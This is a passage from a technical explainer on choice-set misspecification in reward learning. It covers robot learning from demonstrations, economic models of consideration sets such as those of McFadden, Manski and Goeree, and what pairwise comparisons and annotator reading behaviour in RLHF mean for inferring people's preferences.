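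Jonnavittula and Losey apply this to a user who can either tilt a mug or flip it over, with $\beta = 5$. The chance of seeing at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%, and it would take at least 104 demonstrations to raise that chance to 50%. Until the robot knows that a flip was possible, it has nothing to compare the tilted mug with, so it can't learn that the user was trying to keep the mug upright.

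### A small set built from the demonstration

Since people won't show their worse options, Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm generates some. Its assumed set contains the person's demonstrations and, for each one, altered versions that the person could presumably have produced with less skill or care. The algorithm then applies the usual Boltzmann update.

It alters trajectories in three ways. To make a *noisy* version, it adds a random deformation, $\xi' = \xi + A\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is random and the matrix $A$ sets the shape of the deformation. This imitates small slips, such as pushing the joystick up instead of right. To make a *sparse* version, it looks for a trajectory close to the demonstration that needs less input. If $U$ is a sequence of joystick commands and $g(U)$ is the trajectory they produce, the algorithm chooses $U$ to minimise

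$$\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$$

The first term keeps the trajectory near the demonstration, the second penalises total input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The *consistent* version changes the second term to $\lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$, which penalises changes in input from one moment to the next, as if the person had held the joystick steady.

The idea is that commands take effort, and people spend effort on what they care about. If fewer commands would have tipped the cup further, the extra ones were probably meant to keep it upright. Suppose the beginner spills 0.75 and the algorithm calculates that a sloppier attempt would have spilled everything. Its assumed set is then {0.75, 1}, which happens to be correct, and the probability it assigns to "keep upright" rises to 73%.

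Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with limited sight or control. In Lavaworld, the person steered a point towards a goal and could see lava only when it was nearby. In Cartpole, where the person balanced a pole on a cart, and Lander, where they landed a craft on the moon, they could change the controls only every so often. In Swarm, three race cars moved through an obstacle course at once and the person could steer only one at a time. The learners chose among a short, hand-written list of rewards. The comparison included an ideal learner that was given the considered set, a standard Bayesian learner that treated any demonstration as possible, and a learner that added only noisy versions.

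The new algorithm used the simulated people's poor demonstrations to recover what they wanted. The standard learner was more confident than the ideal one, and the two learners with small sets were less confident. The simulated people had various values of $\beta$, so the pattern from Proposition 1 held in these four environments even when people made mistakes.

Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to teach a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, they dropped rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In another, they stacked a marker while the computer added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each task.

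The standard learner reproduced the students' demonstrations, including their faults. The learner with only noisy alternatives also did worse than the full algorithm, which came closest to the true reward weights and had low regret. Regret in this study is the reward lost compared with the best possible trajectory. Freedman and colleagues measured it against a learner that had the right set of options, so the two studies' regrets are not comparable. The students also rated the full algorithm higher in a survey, and the differences were statistically significant.

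This is good evidence that standard inference fails people with limited control, though ten students is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about small sets in general, because every task prevented the students from showing the behaviour they wanted, so the study contained only class B errors. It did not test the method on people who could do the task well, for whom a large set should work better. The learner with only noisy alternatives also assumed a small set and did worse, so which alternatives the set contains must matter as well as how many. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that generating the alternatives requires tuning, which may differ between environments.

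Losey's later work treats nearby behaviour differently. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, train robots to copy people's actions without inferring a reward. Their method treats every action within a distance $\Delta$ of the demonstrated one as one the person may have intended. If someone teaching a robot air hockey hits the puck off-centre, they may have meant to hit it in the centre. The robot looks for a simple policy whose actions stay within $\Delta$ of the demonstrated ones.

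Under the earlier algorithm, by contrast, a nearby trajectory is one that the person turned down. A trajectory that tilts the cup slightly less than the demonstration did is evidence against "keep upright" if the person rejected it, but evidence in favour if they were aiming for it. Sagheb and Losey recommend a small $\Delta$ for experts and a large one for novices, because a larger $\Delta$ produces simpler behaviour that can depart further from what people showed. Under either reading, the designer has to judge how skilled the person is.

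### Does a small set make the learner too confident or too cautious?

Freedman and colleagues also measured entropy, and their results contradict Proposition 1. They define the entropy change as $\Delta H = H(B_H) - H(B_R)$, where $B_H$ is the belief the learner reaches with the person's considered set and $B_R$ is the belief it reaches with the assumed set. A positive value means that the error made the learner overconfident. In their experiment, assuming too few options (A1) made the learner overconfident, with a mean change of +0.256 and the middle half of the runs between 0.115 and 0.415. When the assumed set was too large (A2), the mean was −0.256.

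The coffee example gives the opposite signs. The figures below use the same sets and beliefs as the earlier examples of each class.

| Class | Change reported by Freedman and colleagues | Coffee: entropy with the right set | Coffee: entropy with the assumed set | Coffee: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +0.256 (mean) | 0.13 bits | 0.84 bits | −0.71 |
| A2 | −0.256 (mean) | 0.84 bits | 0.13 bits | +0.71 |
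| B2 | negative (median) | 0.84 bits | 0.53 bits | +0.31 |
| B3 | no clear direction | 0.84 bits | 0.28 bits | +0.56 |

In the A1 row, the smaller set lowers the learner's belief in "keep upright" from 98% (0.13 bits) to 73% (0.84 bits), so the learner is more cautious.

Noise could in principle account for the difference, because the proof of Proposition 1 assumes a person who never slips, while Freedman and colleagues' learner allowed for slips. A Boltzmann learner can become overconfident when its set is too small. If the assumed set is {0, 0.75, 1}, the expert's demonstration raises the learner's belief in "keep upright" to 98.6%, slightly above the correct 98.2%, because the missing options were mostly ones that someone who wanted the cup upright might have chosen. But this is unusual in the coffee example. Of the fifteen smaller sets that contain the demonstrated 0, ten make the learner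 less confident than it should be, three make no difference, and two make it more confident, by at most 0.02 bits. The average change is −0.20 bits. The gridworlds had many more candidate rewards, so overconfidence may have been more common there, and the coffee example can't show what that experiment should have found.

An explainer on an online forum, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, accepts the reported result and offers an intuition for it: a learner that considers few options becomes more confident when it sees the person pick the best of them, whereas a learner that considers many has more alternatives to wonder about. This intuition confuses how predictable the choice is with how much it reveals about the reward. When the coffee learner's set shrinks from five options to two, the probability of the expert's demonstration rises from 64% to 73% under "keep upright"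 and from 1% to 27% under "spill". The demonstration becomes easier to predict under both hypotheses, so it no longer separates them well.

A reversed subtraction or a swapped pair of labels would reconcile the experiment with the proof. The workshop version of the paper by Freedman and colleagues has the same definition and entropy figures as the preprint, so it doesn't reveal a correction. Both versions also give the regret quartiles in the wrong order, with lower and upper quartiles of 0.1664 and 0 for A1, and 0 and −0.1664 for A2. Calculating the quartiles first and changing their signs afterwards would produce this pattern.

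Changing the regret signs could have been legitimate, for instance to match the paper's definition of regret. If someone changed them by mistake, however, A1 would be the class with slightly negative regret, and the first argument for large sets would become an argument for small ones. The entropy quartiles are in the right order, so we have no good evidence of a sign error in the entropy results, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

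### When can a learner work from a subset?

When people make mistakes, assuming too few options can mislead the learner as well as slow it down. An expert with $\beta = 4$ who can produce all five spill levels will produce 0.25 in about 23% of demonstrations. After such a demonstration, a learner that assumes all five levels still raises its probability for "keep upright" to 88%. For a learner that assumes only 0 and 0.25, the probability drops to 27%, because 0.25 is the worse of the two options it assumes the expert had.

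Over many demonstrations, the second learner recovers if it ignores those outside its set. Of the rest, 73% are spills of 0 and 27% are spills of 0.25, so the evidence for "keep upright" accumulates. This is a small case of a result that lets economists work from a subset of the alternatives. McFadden derived it in 1978 for people choosing a home, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, and its formula shows how the correction term works.

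Let $\pi(D \mid i)$ be the probability that the researcher ends up with the subset $D$ when the person has chosen $i$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the choice was $i$, given that the subset is $D$:

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\pi(D \mid i)\, e^{\beta r(i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\, e^{\beta r(j)}}$$

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula for the full set is the same for every option, so it cancels and the researcher does not need the full list. If $\pi(D \mid j)$ is the same for every member of $D$, it also cancels, and the researcher can treat $D$ as the whole choice set. Crawford and colleagues had overlooked this uniform conditioning. If $\pi$ varies, the researcher must keep it in the formula. Estimates are then *consistent*, meaning they approach the true values as the number of observed choices grows.

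Suppose a large town has 100 homes for sale, a small town has 10, and all 110 are equally attractive. For each buyer, a researcher records the home they bought and one random home from the other town. About 91% of buyers choose the large town because it has more homes. Without the correction, the researcher would see buyers choosing large-town homes over small-town homes ten to one and conclude that people strongly prefer the large town. But a given pair of homes is ten times as likely to enter the data when the buyer chose the large-town home, because the researcher then draws the other home from 10 homes instead of 100. Including $\pi$ removes this factor of ten, so the estimated preference is zero.

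Daly, Hess and Dekker (2014), in *Practical solutions for sampling alternatives in large scale models*, note that McFadden's theorem requires the Boltzmann model to be true, and that sampling adds its own error. For a given amount of computation, that error is smallest when researchers sample each alternative roughly in proportion to how likely people are to choose it. The sample should therefore include likely choices, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm mostly adds unlikely ones.

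McFadden's formula also requires that the researcher could have arrived at the same $D$ whichever of its members the person had chosen, a condition McFadden calls *positive conditioning*. A fixed list satisfies it, but a set built around a demonstration generally doesn't. Suppose the learner always adds the next larger spill to whatever the person shows. A demonstration of 0.5 gives the set {0.5, 0.75}. A demonstration of 0.75 would have given {0.75, 1}, so the set {0.5, 0.75} can only come from a demonstration of 0.5. $P(i \mid D)$ is then 1 under every candidate reward, and a learner that applied the correction would learn nothing about the reward.

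If a learner skips the correction, its belief in "keep upright" rises to 73% whether the person spilled nothing, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the cup. That belief comes entirely from the rule for adding alternatives. For example, someone who wants to pour the coffee out but has a lid that lets through only half of it will spill half, and the learner will become 73% sure that they want the cup upright.

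Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm is less rigid than this. Sloppiness might spill more coffee on one trajectory and bring the robot closer to an obstacle on another, so the algorithm can still learn different things from different demonstrations. But it assumes that people care about whatever gets worse when they are less careful. This is plausible for someone teaching a robot, but McFadden's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

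Violating McFadden's conditions may do little harm in practice. In simulations, Crawford and colleagues found that some sets built from a shopper's purchases violated uniform conditioning but performed no worse than a set that satisfied it. The shopper had certainly considered the products in those sets, because she had bought each of them at some point. A robot that invents alternatives has no such evidence that the person considered them.

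### Better and worse options

It can be safer to assume too many options for some people and too few for others. By the earlier calculation for a single added option, an extra option shifts the learner towards the true reward and away from a rival if the option is less likely under the true reward than under the rival, whether or not the person could have performed it. In the coffee example, adding a spill well above the one shown moves the learner towards "keep upright", and adding one well below it does so towards "spill".

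If the person could have shown the best behaviour and did, no option the learner adds to the assumed set can be better than the demonstration. Assuming a large set is then fairly safe, while assuming a small one slows learning. A learner whose set contains all five spill levels assigns 98% probability to the expert's reward after one demonstration, while a learner whose set contains only 0 and 0.25 needs four demonstrations of 0 to reach the same probability.

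If the person couldn't have shown the best behaviour, a large set adds options better than the demonstration, and the learner treats them as ones the person refused. Jonnavittula and Losey had this case in mind. Their set works for the beginner because it leaves out the smaller spills, which the beginner couldn't manage, and keeps a larger one. A set with no alternatives would be even smaller, but it would leave the learner at 50%.

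When the person's skill is unknown, the coffee example favours leaving out the better options. This makes the robot too cautious with an expert, but further demonstrations correct that, whereas assuming too many options for a beginner makes the robot more certain of the wrong reward with each demonstration. With the rule that adds the next larger spill, the robot carries the cup level for both the expert and the beginner. This approach works less well for people with unusual wishes, such as the person pouring out coffee through a lid.

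This advice is circular, because the learner has to leave out the options that are better than the demonstration but can't tell which those are until it knows the reward. Jonnavittula and Losey avoid this problem by treating sloppier behaviour as worse. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could look for choices that seem unrealistic given the set of options it assumes, and then check that set with the person.

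## Can the options a person considered be recovered from data?

People may rarely choose an option because they dislike it or because they haven't noticed it. Suppose a shop sells product A, which every customer sees, and product B, which a customer sees with probability α. Let $u$ be the utility of B minus the utility of A, with β = 1. A customer who sees both picks B with probability $e^u/(1+e^u)$, so B's share of sales is

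$$\text{share} = \alpha \cdot \frac{e^u}{1+e^u}$$

In a made-up example, B's share is 10%. Perhaps everyone sees B but few prefer it to A (α = 1, u = −2.2). Or perhaps only one customer in five sees B, and the customers who see it like it as much as A (α = 0.2, u = 0). More sales data at the same prices won't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a 10% share.

A discount might help distinguish the two explanations. If it raises $u$ by 1, B's share rises to 23% under the first explanation but only 15% under the second, because a discount can't win over customers who never see the product. But the shop has to know how much the discount raises $u$. If it raises $u$ by only 0.43, B's share would also be 15% when everyone sees B. Adding a second discount of the same size would then distinguish the explanations, with predicted shares of 21% if everyone sees B and 18% if one in five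 does.

The discount must also leave attention unchanged. If a sale sign raises the proportion of customers who notice B from 20% to 32%, the share becomes 23%, the same as if everyone had seen B all along.

### A model with two stages

Economists usually handle unknown choice sets with a formula that Charles Manski published in 1977:

$$P(c) = \sum_{C \ni c} P(C)\, P(c \mid C)$$

In the first stage, the person arrives at a set of options $C$ with probability $P(C)$. In the second, they choose from $C$, for example according to the Boltzmann formula. The sum in Manski's formula covers every set that contains the chosen option $c$. In the shop, the possible sets are {A} and {A, B}, with probabilities 1 − α and α, so Manski's formula reduces to the formula for B's share.

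The number of possible sets quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of options grows. With $n$ options, $2^{n-1}$ sets contain any given option, which is 512 sets for ten products. A robot that makes one of four moves ten times has about a million possible move sequences, so the number of sets is roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

Researchers therefore need a simple formula for $P(C)$. A common one assumes that each option $j$ enters the set independently with its own probability $\phi_j$, which requires one number per option instead of one per set. Crawford and colleagues warn that the usual versions give every set a positive probability, including sets the person could never have had, and that this can bias the estimated tastes. Independence also seems wrong for skills, since someone who can carry a cup of coffee and spill only a quarter of it can presumably also spill half.

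Crawford and colleagues call this approach "integrating over" the unknown sets. The alternative, "differencing out", uses McFadden's result about subsets to estimate tastes from options the person certainly considered. It doesn't require a formula for $P(C)$, but it can't recover the other options the person considered.

### What happens when an option disappears

Removing options can also show which ones a person considered. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option the person was ignoring does not change which of the others they consider. So if removing an option they hadn't chosen changes their choice, they must have considered that option and preferred their original choice to it.

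For example, a cyclist visits whichever shop stocks the most bikes, or the nearer one if they tie. The far shop has three bikes and the near shop has two, so she goes to the far shop and buys a red bike. If that shop had not stocked a certain green bike, the shops would have tied, and she would have bought a blue bike from the near one. An observer who sees both choices can infer that she considered the green bike and liked the red one better. The observer cannot tell whether she prefers red to blue, because she never compared them. Under a conventional analysis, her choices would count as irrational, because the red bike was on sale both times.

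The assumption about ignored options is weak, but some assumption is necessary. As Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, we can always claim that a person chose an option because they ignored everything else, in which case the choice is compatible with any preferences.

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, get more from the data by making a stronger assumption. In their model, a person has a fixed ranking of the options, notices each option $a$ independently with probability $\gamma(a)$, and takes the best one they notice. The probability of choosing $a$ from a menu $A$ is

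$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

where $b \succ a$ means that the person prefers $b$ to $a$. They choose $a$ if they notice it and miss everything better. If they notice nothing, they walk away.

Suppose a person prefers $a$ to $b$ but notices $a$ only 30% of the time and $b$ 60% of the time. They choose $a$ 30% of the time and $b$ 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so they choose the worse option more often. If we remove $a$, they choose $b$ 60% of the time, but if we remove $b$, they still choose $a$ only 30% of the time. We can infer the ranking from this asymmetry, because removing a worse option never changes how often the person chooses a better one. Under the Boltzmann formula, removing either option would make the person choose the other more often.

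Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices from every possible menu uniquely determine both their ranking of the options and the probability that they notice each one. The proof assumes that this probability is the same in every menu. If it can vary freely between menus, the model fits any data.

### How far do the estimates move?

Applied economists usually can't remove products from the market one at a time, so they rely on other kinds of variation. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising. The data covered home computer sales from 1996 to 1998, with 2,112 observations, each for one model in one quarter. Goeree combined them with quarterly advertising spending and a survey of 13,400 households' media habits and computer purchases. Goeree assumed that advertising makes a household more likely to know that a computer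 exists but does not make the household like it more. The sum over all possible sets of known computers was impossible to compute, so Goeree simulated a set for each household.

Allowing for limited awareness raised the estimated median markup (the part of the price above production cost) from 5% to 15%. It also made buyers look much less sensitive to price. For one Compaq Presario, the estimated loss of market share from a 1% price rise fell from 29% to 3.5%. Goeree explains the difference with an example of three identical computers, each known to a different group of buyers. Each seller has a monopoly over its group, but a model in which every buyer knows all three computers treats them as close substitutes and overestimates how many buyers a price rise would drive away.

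Apple's PowerBook G3 is a real example of the puzzle about product B. It received excellent reviews but sold few units. The full-information model attributed the low sales to low hidden quality, while Goeree's model estimated a higher quality and attributed them to few people knowing about the laptop.

Nobody observed which computers the households knew about, so these results depend on the assumption that advertising informs people without persuading them. Goeree also fitted a model in which advertising changes tastes directly. Its predictions of when firms would advertise computers in groups were wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 3% for the awareness model. This modestly supports the awareness model.

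Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, drop the assumption that advertising or anything else affects only attention. If everyone in the shop sees both products, cutting B's price should have the same effect as raising A's price by the same amount. Either change would bring B's share to 23%. If the discount on B also attracts attention, it still brings B's share to 23%, but the price rise on A brings it to only 15%, because it doesn't help anyone notice B.

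Their simplest model concerns a customer with a default option, such as last year's insurance plan. The customer is "asleep" and keeps the default, or "wakes up" with probability $\mu$ and considers everything. The probability of waking depends only on the default's price, $p_0$. If $s_j^*$ is the share of option $j$ among people who are awake, its overall share is $s_j = \mu(p_0)\,s_j^*$. When everyone considers everything, the default's price affects $j$'s share exactly as much as $j$'s price affects the default's share. In the difference between these two effects, everything therefore cancels except the effect on attention:

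$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial p_0}\, s_j^* = \frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0}\, s_j$$

Both terms on the left and the share $s_j$ are observable, so we can solve for the change in attention. To get the level of attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone pays attention if the default becomes expensive enough, or they specify a formula for $\mu$.

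Researchers tested a related model, in which people notice each product independently, in an experiment where the choice sets were known. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices from random selections of ten bookshop products at random prices. The computer was more likely to display a product if its price was high. The researchers estimated the model using only the prices and choices, without the record of which products were on screen.

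| | Assuming all ten products | Using the true sets | Recovered from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a dollar on utility | −0.054 | −0.173 | −0.157 or −0.196 |
| Utility of product 1 relative to product 10 | −1.41 | +0.37 | +0.61 or +1.47 |

The last column has two figures because Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used two estimation methods. Assuming that the students chose from the full set of products made them look less than a third as sensitive to price as they were, because they often chose expensive products that happened to be on screen. It also reversed the sign of the estimate for product 1, which the computer rarely displayed. The recovered estimates have the right sign, although they are imprecise for the rarely displayed products.

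This is the best evidence that the separation can work with real people's choices. But Abaluck and Adams-Prassl generated the sets with the same formula they then fitted, so the experiment tests whether the method can handle real preferences and gives little evidence of how it performs when attention follows some other rule.

In a sample of 79,286 elderly Americans choosing prescription drug insurance in 2008 and 2009, about 94% kept their previous plan. If everyone had considered all the plans, the cost of getting used to a new one would have to be $1,224 to explain this. Allowing for inattention lowers the estimate to $287, with only 15% of people considering any plan other than their own. The difference matters for a proposal to move people to cheaper plans automatically while letting them opt out, because people would opt out if switching really cost them $1,224, but not if they had stayed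 only because they hadn't looked at other plans.

Asymmetric responses to price changes can have causes other than inattention. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) gives an example in which buyers consider every option but still respond asymmetrically, because how much they care about price depends on their income.

Predicting choices accurately doesn't show that a model has recovered the options a person considered, either. *Consider or Choose* (2023) finds that considered sets alone can account for the strong predictions of two-stage models. A model could therefore predict purchases well while misjudging how much they depend on attention and how much on taste.

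Some economists make weaker assumptions and accept a range of answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) applies this approach to households' choices of car insurance deductibles, the part of an accident's cost that the household pays. More than three-quarters of the households' choices could be explained only if they had chosen from a limited set of deductibles.

### Do the methods work for trajectories?

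Manski's formula applies to trajectories unchanged, but a robot can't sum over every possible set of them. It could instead compare a few sets that its designer considers plausible. In the coffee example, suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the person can produce all five spill levels or only {0.75, 1}. The table shows its belief in "keep upright" if the person spills three-quarters of the cup every time, with β = 4 as before.

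| Demonstrations | Learner knows the set is {0.75, 1} | Learner allows for both sets | Learner assumes all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 60% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 0.2% |

A learner that allows for the possibility that the person is a beginner avoids the reversal. After one demonstration, it assigns a 79% probability to the person's options being limited, because a spill of exactly 0.75 is not very likely under either reward when all five levels are available.

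This works because the learner has only two candidate rewards. It fails if the learner must also consider the earlier person who wants to spill exactly three-quarters, whose reward is minus the distance from that amount. With only 0.75 and 1 available, this person chooses 0.75 73% of the time, exactly as often as the person who wants the cup upright, so no number of demonstrations from the beginner can separate the two. The learner would have to change what the beginner can do, for instance by providing a steadier joystick that makes it possible to spill only half. The person who wants the cup upright would then usually spill half, while the other would usually still spill three-quarters.

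The steadier joystick adds trajectories the person can choose, which serves the same purpose for a robot as changing the menu does in Manzini and Mariotti's work. Removing trajectories is also possible, but harder to do without side effects. Closing a door removes every trajectory that passes through it, and the barrier may draw attention to a door the person had been ignoring, which would violate the assumption in *Revealed Attention*.

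Goeree's method needs something that affects awareness of an option but not its reward. A robot could mention a route to some users, chosen at random. If many more people take the route after hearing about it, they probably hadn't considered it before. The inference fails if people treat the mention as a recommendation.

The price method also has an equivalent. Suppose a building has two doors and the robot can add the same short delay at either one. If everyone considers both doors and follows the Boltzmann formula, a small delay at the left door sends as many extra people to the right door as the same delay at the right door sends to the left. An asymmetry would suggest that the delay was changing which door people noticed. But the method detects only attention that changes with the delay. A beginner who can't keep a cup upright still can't when the reward for doing so increases, so the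 responses show no asymmetry.

All of these methods need many choices from the same person, or from people with similar tastes, but robots often have only a few demonstrations. This may be one reason why little research on reward learning estimates considered sets, even in 2025 and 2026. The two methods from 2025 for people with limited control, by Li and colleagues and by Sagheb and Losey, avoid having to estimate the set.

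### Signs that the assumed set is wrong

A learner may not need to recover the exact set of options a person considered if it can detect that its assumed set is wrong. The clearest sign is a choice outside the assumed set, but no such choice can occur if the learner assumes every trajectory was possible.

A low fitted β is a less reliable sign that the learner has assumed the wrong options. A person who seems to choose almost at random may not have had the better options available. Suppose the learner knows that the beginner wants the cup upright, assumes all five spill levels were available, and estimates β from many demonstrations. The best non-negative value is zero, which is a clear warning. But if "spill" is also a candidate reward, the learner can fit the same demonstrations with "spill" and a β of 3.2, not far below the true value of 4. The behaviour then looks competent, so the fitted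 β gives no warning that the learner has inferred the wrong reward.

The economic studies also show that the estimate of β can shift in either direction. Only the product of β and the reward is identifiable, so the weak price effect in the bookshop experiment could be mistaken for a low β. In Goeree's study, assuming that buyers knew about every computer made them look more sensitive to price than they were. Even when β really is low, the cause could be false beliefs or a reward missing from the learner's model.

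Economists can also estimate the same tastes from a larger and a smaller set of options and check whether the estimates agree. If people considered everything in both sets, any difference should be sampling noise. Crawford and colleagues applied this check, called a Hausman test, to their chocolate-bar data. For 66% of the sample, the price estimates from all bars differed at the 1% significance level from those based only on bars the buyer had bought before. When they compared bars bought in the last 12 months with bars bought in the last 11, the estimates did not differ significantly even at the 10% level for 66% of the sample. This suggests that many buyers considered the bars they had recently bought but not the whole range.

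A robot could run a similar check by inferring the reward twice, once from a large set of options and once from a small one. For the coffee beginner, the two answers would be 12% and 73%, so the robot should at least hesitate. Disagreement doesn't show which set is right, and it can also mean that the Boltzmann formula describes the person poorly.

Gaze data give more direct evidence about whether a person considered a visible option. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend using them to adjust the probability that a person considered an option, without treating them as proof. People can glance at a packet without thinking about it, or remember one without looking at it. In the peanut example, if eye tracking lowers the probability that the shopper considered the plain pack from 100% to 50%, the learner's belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging falls from 88% to 63%. If the probability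 drops to 10%, the belief falls to 52%. Gaze data are less useful for demonstrations, because a person can't look at a trajectory that nobody has performed.

The robot can also ask people which options they considered or were able to carry out. Some economists survey people about which products they considered, and a robot could ask whether the user was able to hold the cup level. If the user says no, the robot can remove the impossible options from the set it assumes the user chose from. Asking about an unnoticed option also reveals it, because a commuter who hears "Did you think of taking the short route?" now knows that there is one. The answer helps the robot interpret the commuter's past journeys, but the commuter may consider the short route on the next one.

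## Why does a pairwise comparison fix the choice set, and when does it not?

A learner doesn't have to guess which options a person was choosing between if it picked the options itself. In a pairwise comparison, it shows the person two trajectories, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and asks which is better. The Boltzmann formula then has only two terms in its denominator:

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r, \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}}$$

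For a pairwise comparison, the learner can calculate both terms in the denominator for any candidate reward. For a demonstration, the denominator has one term for every trajectory the person might have produced. Engineers usually approximate this sum, and they have to guess which trajectories to include.

A person can compare two behaviors without being able to perform them or think of them unprompted. The coffee beginner always spills at least three-quarters of the cup, but can watch a video of a robot spilling nothing and say they prefer it. With the earlier numbers (two candidate rewards, equally likely at first, and β = 4), the log-odds of "keep upright" after a comparison are β times the rejected spill minus the chosen spill, with the subtraction done first.

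| Evidence from the beginner | Options in the denominator | Belief in "keep upright" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates 0.75 | 0.75 and 1 (correct) | 73% |
| Demonstrates 0.75 | all five levels (wrong) | 12% |
| Prefers 0 to 0.25 | 0 and 0.25 | 73% |
| Prefers 0 to 0.75 | 0 and 0.75 | 95% |
| Prefers 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 | 98% |

The last row matches what the learner gets from an expert's perfect demonstration. A comparison can also distinguish someone who wants the cup upright from someone who wants to spill exactly three-quarters of it, which the beginner's demonstrations never could. If the learner shows spills of 0 and 0.75, the first person picks 0 about 95% of the time, and the second picks it about 5% of the time.

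### How much does one answer tell the learner?

The disadvantage of comparisons is that each answer carries little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a comparison provides at most 1 bit, because it has only two possible answers. A choice among 1,024 trajectories provides up to 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

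These are upper limits, and the actual amount depends on the options. In the coffee example there is only 1 bit to learn, since there are two equally likely candidate rewards. Comparing a spill of 0 with a spill of 1 provides 0.87 bits on average. That is more than the 0.69 bits from a demonstration by someone who can produce all five levels, because that person sometimes shows a middling spill, which reveals little. Comparing 0 with 0.25 provides only 0.16 bits.

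Demonstrations have a larger advantage over comparisons when there are many possible trajectories. Suppose the learner wants to find a person's favourite among 1,024. If every comparison halves the remaining candidates, ten error-free comparisons are enough. But if ranking one pair gives no information about the others, each comparison eliminates only one trajectory, so the learner needs 1,023. Someone who demonstrates their favourite has already done this search, whereas with comparisons the learner has to do it. Jeon and colleagues describe this benefit of an implicit choice set.

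With enough data, comparisons can overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free comparisons leave a smaller range of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations do. A demonstration only ranks the best trajectory above the others with the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. But the pairs must be informative. When Larian and colleagues drew queries at random on small maps containing lava and simulated the feedback, the learner did better with emergency stops than with comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

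### Do people take in both options?

A person may not take in everything the learner shows them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with three people judging each pair. The software blurred the words until people moved the mouse over them, which recorded what they read.

People often decided before they finished reading. On average they skipped 22 words of the reply they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose, mostly near the end. They reread the chosen reply in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%.

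Skipping may be harmless, since someone who finds a serious mistake in the first line has little reason to read on. People who agreed with each other had also read about as much as those who disagreed. But two people who both skip the last paragraph can agree even though they missed the same thing. The mouse also slowed people down, so they may have skipped more than they normally would.

Unfinished viewing can reverse the inferred reward even when the choice set is correct. Suppose the learner shows two clips of a robot carrying coffee. In clip A, the robot spills a quarter of the cup near the start. In clip B, it spills nothing until the end, when it drops the whole cup. A viewer who wants the cup upright but watches only the first half of each clip will probably choose B. The learner assumes they watched to the end, so its belief in "keep upright" falls from 50% to 5%. Such a viewer picks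 B 73% of the time, so more comparisons of this kind make the learner more certain of the wrong reward. Both clips were in the considered set, but the learner grounded them in outcomes the viewer hadn't seen. (A clip that stops before its consequences have played out raises a separate problem, because the viewer must then imagine the rest.)

People also don't always seem to have firm preferences between the options. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI-written texts, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the chosen text for the rejected one after the choice. Some people didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the text they had rejected. This doesn't show that they read carelessly when choosing, because the swap came later. Others who didn't notice gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had evidently taken in something about it.

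Participants in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with existing labels in a widely used dataset only 56% of the time. De Langis and colleagues found 59% agreement using the same dataset. Guessing would give 50%. Low agreement could reflect carelessness, different tastes, or replies of nearly equal quality.

Random carelessness is fairly harmless because the learner can represent it with a lower β, but carelessness that favours one answer is worse. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback on language models and found this bias. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though the remaining annotators weren't necessarily right.

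### Options that the learner never shows

A comparison shows which of two options is better, but both may be poor. If the learner only shows spills of 0.75 and 1, the beginner will usually choose 0.75, and the learner can't tell whether the beginner would have preferred no spill. To find out, it has to produce a better option. This can be difficult for a language model because people often compare replies written by the model itself, so if it never writes the best reply, that reply never appears in a comparison.

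Bad options can be missing too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, wanted people to compare the movements of a robot arm. Arbitrary movements would be unsafe on a real arm, and a safety filter would have left only acceptable ones. Citing earlier work, they warn that a reward model based only on acceptable movements overrates behaviour that people reject. They showed people simulated movements instead.

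Some combinations of features may also never appear. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that always answers questions about work in a formal tone. No comparison of its answers can reveal whether people would prefer an informal tone for these questions. To find out, the learner would have to write informal answers deliberately.

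### When the pairs depend on the person

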